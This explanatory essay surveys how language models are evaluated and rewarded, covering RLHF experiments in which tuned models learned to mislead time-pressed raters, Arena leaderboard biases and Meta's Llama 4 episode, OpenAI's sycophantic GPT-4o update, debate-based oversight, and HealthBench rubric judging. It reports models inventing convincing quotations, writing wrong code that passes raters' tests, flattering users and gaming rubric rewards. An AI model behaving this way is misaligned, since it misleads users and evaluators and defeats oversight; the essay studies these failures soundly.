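The researchers tried two reward models for question answering, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes about chat answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

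| | Raters' accuracy before RL | Raters' accuracy after RL | Wrong outputs accepted before RL | Wrong outputs accepted after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The tuned models were hardly more accurate than the untuned ones, but raters approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, raters judged the outputs less accurately than chance.

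The raters tried at least as hard after RL tuning. They spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent, and its made-up quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, while the untuned model's usually failed the first. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people much less often.

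Raters probably made many of the errors on the passages because they had too little time. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words, so reading all of it in three minutes would require about five times an ordinary reading speed. Raters had to rely heavily on the argument and whatever parts of the passage they could find.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Neither model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so a more persuasive argument was almost the only way to raise the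 reward. When they reran the original training, the tuned model came to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story and used a newer model that reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original setup had stayed around 50%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy again stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the difference in learning, while the newer model or its reasoning may have prevented the decline.

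The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read programs that confused raters. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, the experiment with the task-specific reward, or any of the tests with people. The original paper's first author told them that hiding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had also worked without the whole text. But according to that study's published design, the judges had other aids, such as reliable quotations from the text.

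The table still shows how easily people under time pressure accept a well-argued wrong answer. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, because a model that can see the evidence its reward depends on can often raise that reward by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measured how strongly the incentive affects models in practice.

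### Ranking models by votes

The general reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. There is no reference answer, so a model can keep gaining votes however much its answers differ from what a person would write. But models compete only with each other, so a high rank doesn't show that a model's answers are better than a person's.

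Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives the formula. If models i and j have strengths xᵢ and xⱼ, the probability that i wins is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ))).

OpenAI's reward model for summaries used the same function of a score difference. Arena rescales the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A model with 1,300 points should therefore beat one with 1,200 points with probability

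1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64.

A lead of 17 points gives a probability of only 0.52, so models several places apart can be almost equally popular.

Unlike a simple share of wins, the fitted scores adjust for each model's opponents. They also depend on the assumption that one number can describe a model's strength. If users prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. This could happen if the models had different specialties and were compared on different kinds of prompts.

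### Correcting for length and style

Voters may choose an answer for its layout or length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated these effects by adding style to the formula:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ + γz))).

Here z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the strength of its effect on votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total. Suppose the answers have 600 and 200 tokens and γ is 1. Then z is 0.5, and the longer answer has a 62% chance of winning even if the models are equally strong. The calculation estimates γ from all the votes and ranks the models by x alone.

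Li and colleagues also corrected for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, but length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later added emojis and tone to the correction. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a similar correction for a test graded by a model judge, which raised the correlation between the test's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

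These corrections rely on observed votes, not on experiments that change only an answer's style. As with the summaries, controlling for length can remove credit for a real gain in quality. The corrections also cover only features that someone has thought to count, such as headings and emojis, so they don't account for a made-up quotation.

Raters can also give accuracy too little weight. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating qualities such as accuracy separately improved language models' judgments but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. Reward models can learn such biases in training. *From Lists to Emojis* found that less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a particular format.

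### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the Arena score of one of them, Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version ranked second on Arena was an "experimental chat version", different from the one Meta had released. It wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and controlling for style moved it to fifth place. The released version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

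The organizers said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model for human preference, and they published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that the model's name included "Experimental". But Meta didn't tell readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

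The votes showed that users liked the experimental version, but it was a mistake to treat its popularity as evidence about another model or about qualities that voters had not judged. The released version's 32nd place is also a poor measure of its ability. The Decoder points out that many scores differed only marginally and that an older Qwen 2.5 model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before the release. Developers did not have to publish the scores of private versions, so they could test many and reveal only the best. The paper analyzed about two million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

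Testing several versions of a model and choosing the highest score exaggerates the model's strength even if the versions are equally good, because the scores are noisy. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but choosing the higher score is biased even when the gap is only noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so publishing the higher of the two would overstate the model's strength by about 6 points on average.

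The two sides disagree about how large the bias becomes with more versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of 10, 20 and 50 should be about 1.54, 1.87 and 2.25 standard deviations above the average. The three claims therefore imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points.

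So most of the disagreement is about how much the versions vary. Arena's estimate is plausible if the versions' scores differ only by luck in the voting, and new votes after release would remove that bias. Singh and colleagues also simulated real differences between versions. Arena objects that they chose the amount of variation arbitrarily, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. But if a developer gains an advantage by choosing the version that best suits voters' tastes, new votes can't remove it, because new voters will favor that version too.

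The two sides disagree less about access to data than their figures suggest. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9%, but Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately from models whose weights anyone can download. The shares for these two groups were 8.9% and 29.7%, or 38.6% in total. Singh and colleagues were more concerned that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the data, which could help them tune models for Arena.

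A model trained by imitation had a win rate of 23.5% on Arena-Hard, a separate test built from Arena prompts, when none of its training examples came from Arena, and 49.9% when 70% did. As Arena noted, the test has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained among human voters.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every tested version's score and limit the number of private versions. LMArena, as the organization was then called, kept private testing in its policy of May 27, 2025, but said that all developers could test several versions. If more than 10 versions were tested in parallel before a release, LMArena would mark the public model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025.

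### Beyond a vote on two answers

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a filter for anomalous voters in September 2025 and a separate ranking in November for the 5.5% of prompts that it classed as expert-level. Such prompts can separate models better, but the people voting may not be able to judge the answers. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Users favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

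Arena's ranking for AI agents, introduced in June 2026, also uses evidence such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. Its original "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that was right the first time got no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to include every response it could judge. In October, it made a similar change to the score for recovering from failed computer commands, which had ignored sessions without failures.

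### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user approval in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, told them what they wanted to hear, validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model generally did well in offline tests, which were run on stored prompts before release and covered areas such as mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in actual use, and tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users also seemed to like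 the new version.

Some expert testers who talked with the model before release felt its behavior was slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and they did not specifically identify sycophancy, which no launch test measured. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI published no figures and changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

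The A/B test was not an independent check because it used the same kind of rating as the reward. Shy-hunyuan-MT had a similar advantage in the automatic translation ranking. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up soon after an answer, before they know whether following the advice was a good idea.

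By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The expert testers had noticed something that didn't show up in ratings from many more users, partly because the testers were asking how the model ought to behave, while a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked an answer.

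### Time, expertise and the wish to be pleased

The raters in the passage experiment could have done better with more time, since ordinary readers without a deadline had supplied the correct answers. But someone who can't program may not find a bug even after a whole day. That person needs an expert or something easier to check, such as an input that makes the program give an obviously wrong result.

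A preference for pleasing answers is harder to correct, because the rater may not be making a mistake. A user can know that praise is exaggerated and still enjoy it. To find out why a rater chose a flawed answer, an evaluator can give the rater more time, bring in an expert, or point out the fault and ask the rater to choose again. If the rater still picks the flattering answer, the evaluator needs to ask a different question, such as whether the answer is accurate or whether following it would help.

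### Critiques and debates for weaker judges

Models can supply some of the time and expertise that raters lack by criticizing each other's answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but they were also better critics.

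In a debate, models argue about an answer in front of a judge. Earlier results were mixed. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see a passage and the debaters could quote from it, but the advantage shrank when the judge could see it too. Two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little or not at all when weaker models judged stronger ones and could see the relevant information.

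Elasky and colleagues tested debate in this more difficult setting in May 2026. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its answer. The same model, in a separate role as critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model received the problem, the answer and all the arguments, then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the only arguments it received were the proposer's. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

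They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for recognizing correct answers and another for recognizing wrong ones. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 74% of the answers are correct, such a judge is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43. The table also shows how often judges checked the answer themselves in cases where their verdict was correct:

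| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
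| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges but did not measurably help the last two. A simpler prompt reduced the first judge's gain to 7.3 points. A judge could benefit even when it was much weaker than the debater. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a critic could point it to a specific inconsistency to check.

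Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. In the two cases where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them. Because these problems occurred together, the experiment can't show whether fixing only one would be enough. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule.

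Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals left the verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases where debate helped, so a developer could get nearly the same result with less compute by using a single independent critique. On the programming problems, a second model arguing for its own answer did not replace the critic, because it gave the judge no reason to doubt the proposed answer.

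These results are encouraging for checking a model that knows more than its judge, but they don't guarantee that such help will keep working as models get stronger. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues tested several oversight methods, including debate. Every method's success rate fell as the supervised model became stronger. Elasky and colleagues also did not use human judges or train a model on the debate verdicts, and they tested only problems whose answers a program could check. In chat, a critic could expose a false claim in a flattering answer, but users might still give the answer a thumbs-up because it flatters them.

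## Health advice graded against physicians' rubrics

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually can't tell whether the answer is medically sound, so users' votes are a poor guide to its quality. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and physicians can't check every reply. For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians instead wrote in advance what a good reply should and should not contain. A model then checks each reply against their list.

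### From criteria to a score

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create HealthBench's 5,000 realistic conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. In each conversation, the model must write the best possible reply to the user's last message. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) gives as examples facts that the reply should include and technical jargon that it should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the reply against each criterion.

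Every criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and the only possible verdicts are "met" and "not met". Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the formula for a reply's score:

score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points).

Suppose a woman writes that her 70-year-old father, who takes the anti-clotting drug warfarin, hit his head this morning and now has a headache. She asks which painkiller he can take.

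| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says he needs emergency care to rule out bleeding in the head | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about vomiting, confusion or weakness | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Says it is safe to wait and see | −8 | Not met | Met |

The positive points add up to 20. Reply A earns 15 of them, or 75%. Reply B earns 5 + 2 − 8 = −1, or −5%. The two replies average 35%.

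The benchmark's score is the average over all conversations, but a negative average is reported as zero, which can hide how badly a model did. In a 2025 OpenAI chart, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. Its average on the Hard set may have been negative before it was raised to zero. GPT-5 scored 67.2% on HealthBench and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard in the same chart.

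### Whether the judge agrees with physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on 34 consensus criteria, which are shared across many conversations. Physicians had graded 29,511 model replies against them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the test on a sample of these replies, and *MeditronFO* (2026) tried another judge, the open model Gemma-4-31B. All of them used macro-F1, here calculated over the verdicts "met" and "not met":

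| Grader | Macro-F1 against physicians |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI's result | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1, repeated test | 0.707 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 |
| A physician, compared with the other physicians | 0.672 |

If half the correct verdicts were "met" and errors were equally common in both directions, a macro-F1 of 0.71 would mean that the judge and a physician agreed 71% of the time. Both judges match a physician about as well as another physician does, but this is a low standard because the physicians often disagreed with each other.

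Two judges with nearly the same agreement can still give very different scores. OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b, using little reasoning, scored 53.0% on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 6.9 points more with Gemma. On HealthBench Hard, it scored 22.8% with GPT-4.1 and 11.6 points more with Gemma. Switching judges changed the scores more than having the model reason at high effort, which added 4.6 points on HealthBench and 7.2 on HealthBench Hard.

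The test against physicians covered only the consensus criteria, so it couldn't reveal this difference. Gemma is more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation, and these made up 85% of the criteria in the study of Google's summaries. *MeditronFO* concludes that no single constant can convert one judge's scores into another's, and that models should be compared only under the same judge.

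### When physicians could no longer raise the score

OpenAI also asked physicians to edit models' replies to improve them. The physicians improved replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models but not those from GPT-4.1 and o3, its newest models in April 2025. Replies from those two models also scored higher than replies physicians had written themselves. According to The Decoder, OpenAI pointed out that physicians don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

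Physicians in the experiment could no longer raise the HealthBench score, but they may still have improved the replies, because the score doesn't capture every improvement. It stays the same if a physician corrects a mistake that no criterion mentions, and it can fall if they cut a minor point to make urgent advice stand out.

HealthBench has since lost most of its ability to distinguish between models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks published in November, tested eight models, ranging from the cheap Qwen3.8 27B to GPT-6 Astra. It excluded HealthBench because the standard deviation of the eight scores was no more than 4 points. It excluded three other benchmarks because the best models scored 85 or higher. Even the best models didn't get close to full marks on HealthBench, so the lost points may partly reflect disputed criteria or the judge's errors.

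### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model. At least three physicians reviewed each case over three rounds, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The judge is GPT-5.4, and the score includes a penalty for long replies.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the first results. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of GPT-5.4 with tools for medical work, scored 59.0, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

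*InclusionMed* breaks down newer models' scores by type of task. These are five of the ten models it analyzed:

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Patient communication | Safety and ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.4 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
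| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 21.0 |

Of the five kinds of clinical work, GPT-6 Astra scored lowest on research and teaching, at 61.4, so its overall score must be at least that high, well above the physicians' 43.7. All ten models did worse on treatment than on diagnosis. They did best on communicating with patients, but those scores are less certain because this is the smallest category, with at most 32 cases. When *InclusionMed* grouped the criteria by what they test, the models were weakest at asking for missing information, with a median pass rate of 66.1%.

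A score also depends on how much of the conversation the model receives. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user asks a follow-up question. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a common testing program passed on only the last message, which might be just a request to put the information in a table. When they passed on the whole conversation, their own medical system's score rose from 52.2 to 58.5, although the system had not changed.

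### Replies better than the rubric's author foresaw

A model can score higher than the people who wrote the rubrics, because a reply earns points for meeting the listed criteria, not for resembling a physician's reply. The people who write the criteria don't need to be able to write a perfect answer themselves. Listing what a good reply needs, with colleagues checking the list, is probably easier than remembering everything while writing one. This would help explain why physicians earned less than half the available points.

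But the rubric covers only what the physicians who wrote it thought of. If a reply to the warfarin question also tells the daughter to bring her father's latest clotting test to the hospital, that advice could help the doctors but earns no points. Another reply might meet all four positive criteria and still score 100% after recommending a double dose of warfarin next time, which would be dangerous.

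Rubrics can also go out of date. If a new trial changes the recommended treatment, a model may lose points for recommending the new one. *InclusionMed* examines whether a benchmark's standards still hold as medical guidelines change.

A physician could add a general criterion to the rubric, such as a penalty for any dangerous advice, but this would cover the doubled warfarin dose only if the judge could recognize it as dangerous. A weaker judge can grade a stronger model on a specific criterion because it only has to find a stated point in the text, whereas a general criterion requires medical knowledge that the rubric doesn't supply.

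Physicians who compare whole replies can notice merits and errors that a rubric doesn't mention. OpenAI reported such a comparison in June 2026. Physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel rated 3,500 replies from these physicians and from models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models on every measure, including accuracy, communication and completeness. It also found fewer missed warning signs in GPT-5.5 Instant's replies. This supports the rubric results with a different method, but OpenAI was again testing its own model, and physicians' preference for thorough-looking replies could affect both methods.

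### Known faults of model judges

Models are worse at judging answers to questions they can't answer themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models by having them answer questions and then judge whether weaker models' answers were correct. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B's judgments had an F1 score of 88.8% when it had answered the question correctly and 32.7% when it had not.

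Part of that drop comes from the judges' leniency rather than their ignorance. On average, the share of answers the eleven judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. When a judge got a question wrong, the weaker model had usually got it wrong too, so a lenient judge would do badly on such questions whatever it knew. Having each judge use its own answer as a reference made its skill at judging depend more closely on its skill at answering. This makes it easier to choose a good judge but doesn't help with questions the judge can't answer.

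Judges that compare two replies can also give a different verdict when the order changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on the same pairs in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs and the much weaker Llama3-8B on 76.2%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People had an inconsistency rate of about 33% on complex tasks. HealthBench avoids this problem because its judge grades one reply at a time. In the paper's tests, having judges write their own rubric before comparing replies reduced inconsistency by 16.1%.

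Grading one reply at a time doesn't remove the advantage of length, since a longer reply has more chances to mention a listed point. HealthBench Professional therefore uses the adjusted score

s − c(ℓ − 2,000),

where s is the original score, ℓ is the reply's length in characters and c is 0.0000294. Each extra 1,000 characters costs 2.94 percentage points. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same method to HealthBench Hard, where 1,000 characters cost 7.84 points. KMed-31B's replies averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Working backward from the adjusted scores, KMed-31B led by about 42 to 39 before the adjustment and trailed by 25 to 41 after it. As with summaries and chat answers, correcting for length can also remove credit for useful detail.

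It is harder to establish whether judges favor models related to them. In *InclusionMed*'s results, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the top two places in all six named specialties of HealthBench Professional, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. On PhysicianBench, where programs check part of the work, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%. Either self-preference or a difference in skills could produce this pattern, because PhysicianBench tests work with medical records, not written advice. OpenAI also uses feedback from its network of physicians to improve its models, which may bring their replies closer to what its rubrics reward.

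Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, built on Google's Gemini models, scored 62.7 on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a system from another family for comparison, the higher score from the Gemini judge could reflect either self-preference or general leniency. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used control judges to separate the two. They tested five judges on replies from an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and none met their threshold for favoring its own family. The study is preliminary because no dental expert has graded the replies, and they warn that judges can agree and all be wrong.

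Using several judges may not settle such disputes. JMIR describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that used three models to grade specialized medical tools and general models on HealthBench and another benchmark. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the benchmarks' answers, which could bias the judges toward those models.

Judges can also misread the criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that judges often replace the definition they are given with their own and let one quality influence their score for another, as when a text's fluency affects its relevance score. Researchers sometimes supply faulty definitions too. One summarization study examined in the paper gave its judge a definition that confused fluency with a speech disorder.

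### Correcting for the judge's errors

If physicians check a sample of the judge's verdicts, an evaluator can correct the overall result. Suppose each reply is either good or bad. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good replies that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad replies that it accepts. If the true share of good replies is t, the judge will accept a share

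observed = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to estimate how often a model fails.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If it accepts 70% of a model's replies overall, the true share of good replies is (0.7 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 71%, so the judge's errors almost cancel out. Now suppose a new model writes more persuasively, and the judge accepts 35% of its bad replies and still 90% of its good ones. If the judge again accepts 70% overall, the true share is (0.7 − 0.35)/(0.9 − 0.35), or 64%. The two models have the same acceptance rate, even though the new one gives fewer good replies.

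An evaluator who reused the old error rates would miss this. A judge's error rates depend on the replies as well as the judge, and the correction assumes that the checked sample comes from the same model as the rest. Physicians therefore have to check a fresh sample for each new model, especially after RL tuning, which can make bad replies more convincing. Evaluators should also measure error rates separately for each type of rubric criterion, since Gemma's leniency varied by type.

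The correction can be imprecise. If physicians check 100 replies in the first example, the uncertainty in TPR and FPR alone gives the result a standard error of about 4.7 points, compared with 4.5 from ignoring the judge and using only the physicians' 100 verdicts. Shen and colleagues improve accuracy without more labels by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and by limiting the error rates to a range consistent with the checked sample. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and a version that groups replies by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. If TPR and FPR are equal, however, the judge accepts good and bad replies equally often, so no method can get any information from it.

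### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric score can also serve as the reward in RL tuning. Because a rubric gives partial credit, the model can learn from small improvements. In the warfarin example, a reply that recommends emergency care but asks no questions gets a lower reward than one that also asks questions. A pass-or-fail grade might treat them the same.

In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, training with rubric rewards improved the model until over-optimization set in. Developers who looked only at the training judge's scores would have chosen a later, worse version.

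The judge used for testing should therefore differ from the training judge, which will probably accept the bad replies it wrongly rewarded. If a different judge usually accepts 20% of bad replies, and its mistakes are unrelated to the training judge's, it would reject about 80% of the bad replies that the training judge accepted. Judges from the same family, or trained on similar data, may share more mistakes.

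RL also makes judging harder, because the judge has to compare replies from a single model that differ only slightly. Feng and colleagues simulated this by having Gemini-2.5-Flash write all six replies to each question. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on these as on replies from six models of very different ability. These judges compared replies directly, so the increase may be smaller when a judge checks each reply against specific criteria.

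Changing the judge doesn't help if the rubrics are incomplete, as they were in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a model could learn to end every reply by asking about other symptoms, because many rubrics reward asking for information. Any judge that applied those rubrics correctly would award the points, even when the user had already described the symptoms.

Physicians can expose this kind of problem by comparing replies from before and after tuning, without seeing the training rubric, and explaining what they dislike about the ones that scored highest. The developers can add those faults to the next rubric, but the model will then be training against the new criteria too, so they will need new questions and another review by physicians.

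## Professional work and fiction compared by experts

HealthBench's physicians wrote down in advance what a good reply should contain. This is harder for a sales presentation or a short story, because an expert can often recognize good work without being able to list everything that makes it good. Researchers therefore ask experts to compare finished pieces, usually one by a model and one by a person.

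### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It covers 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to audio and video technicians, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total earnings, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital.

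Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, called the deliverable. At least three people reviewed every task. The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Half of the 220 would take a professional five hours or more, and the longest would take 100 hours.

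One task reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan has to show every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker for five musicians, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Many layouts would be acceptable, so a program can't grade the plan by comparing it with a stored one.

An expert from the same occupation grades a task by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more deliverables without being told who made them. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the deliverables, so experts may sometimes have guessed who made them. For instance, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

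### How often the experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each grade a value of 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two grades, H₁ and H₂, as the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

By this measure, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

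These figures are less impressive than they look because graders would often agree by chance. Two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, and two choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would agree 56% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because graders usually preferred the human's work to theirs. If two graders each prefer the human's work 90% of the time, they will agree in 82% of cases even if their choices are unrelated.

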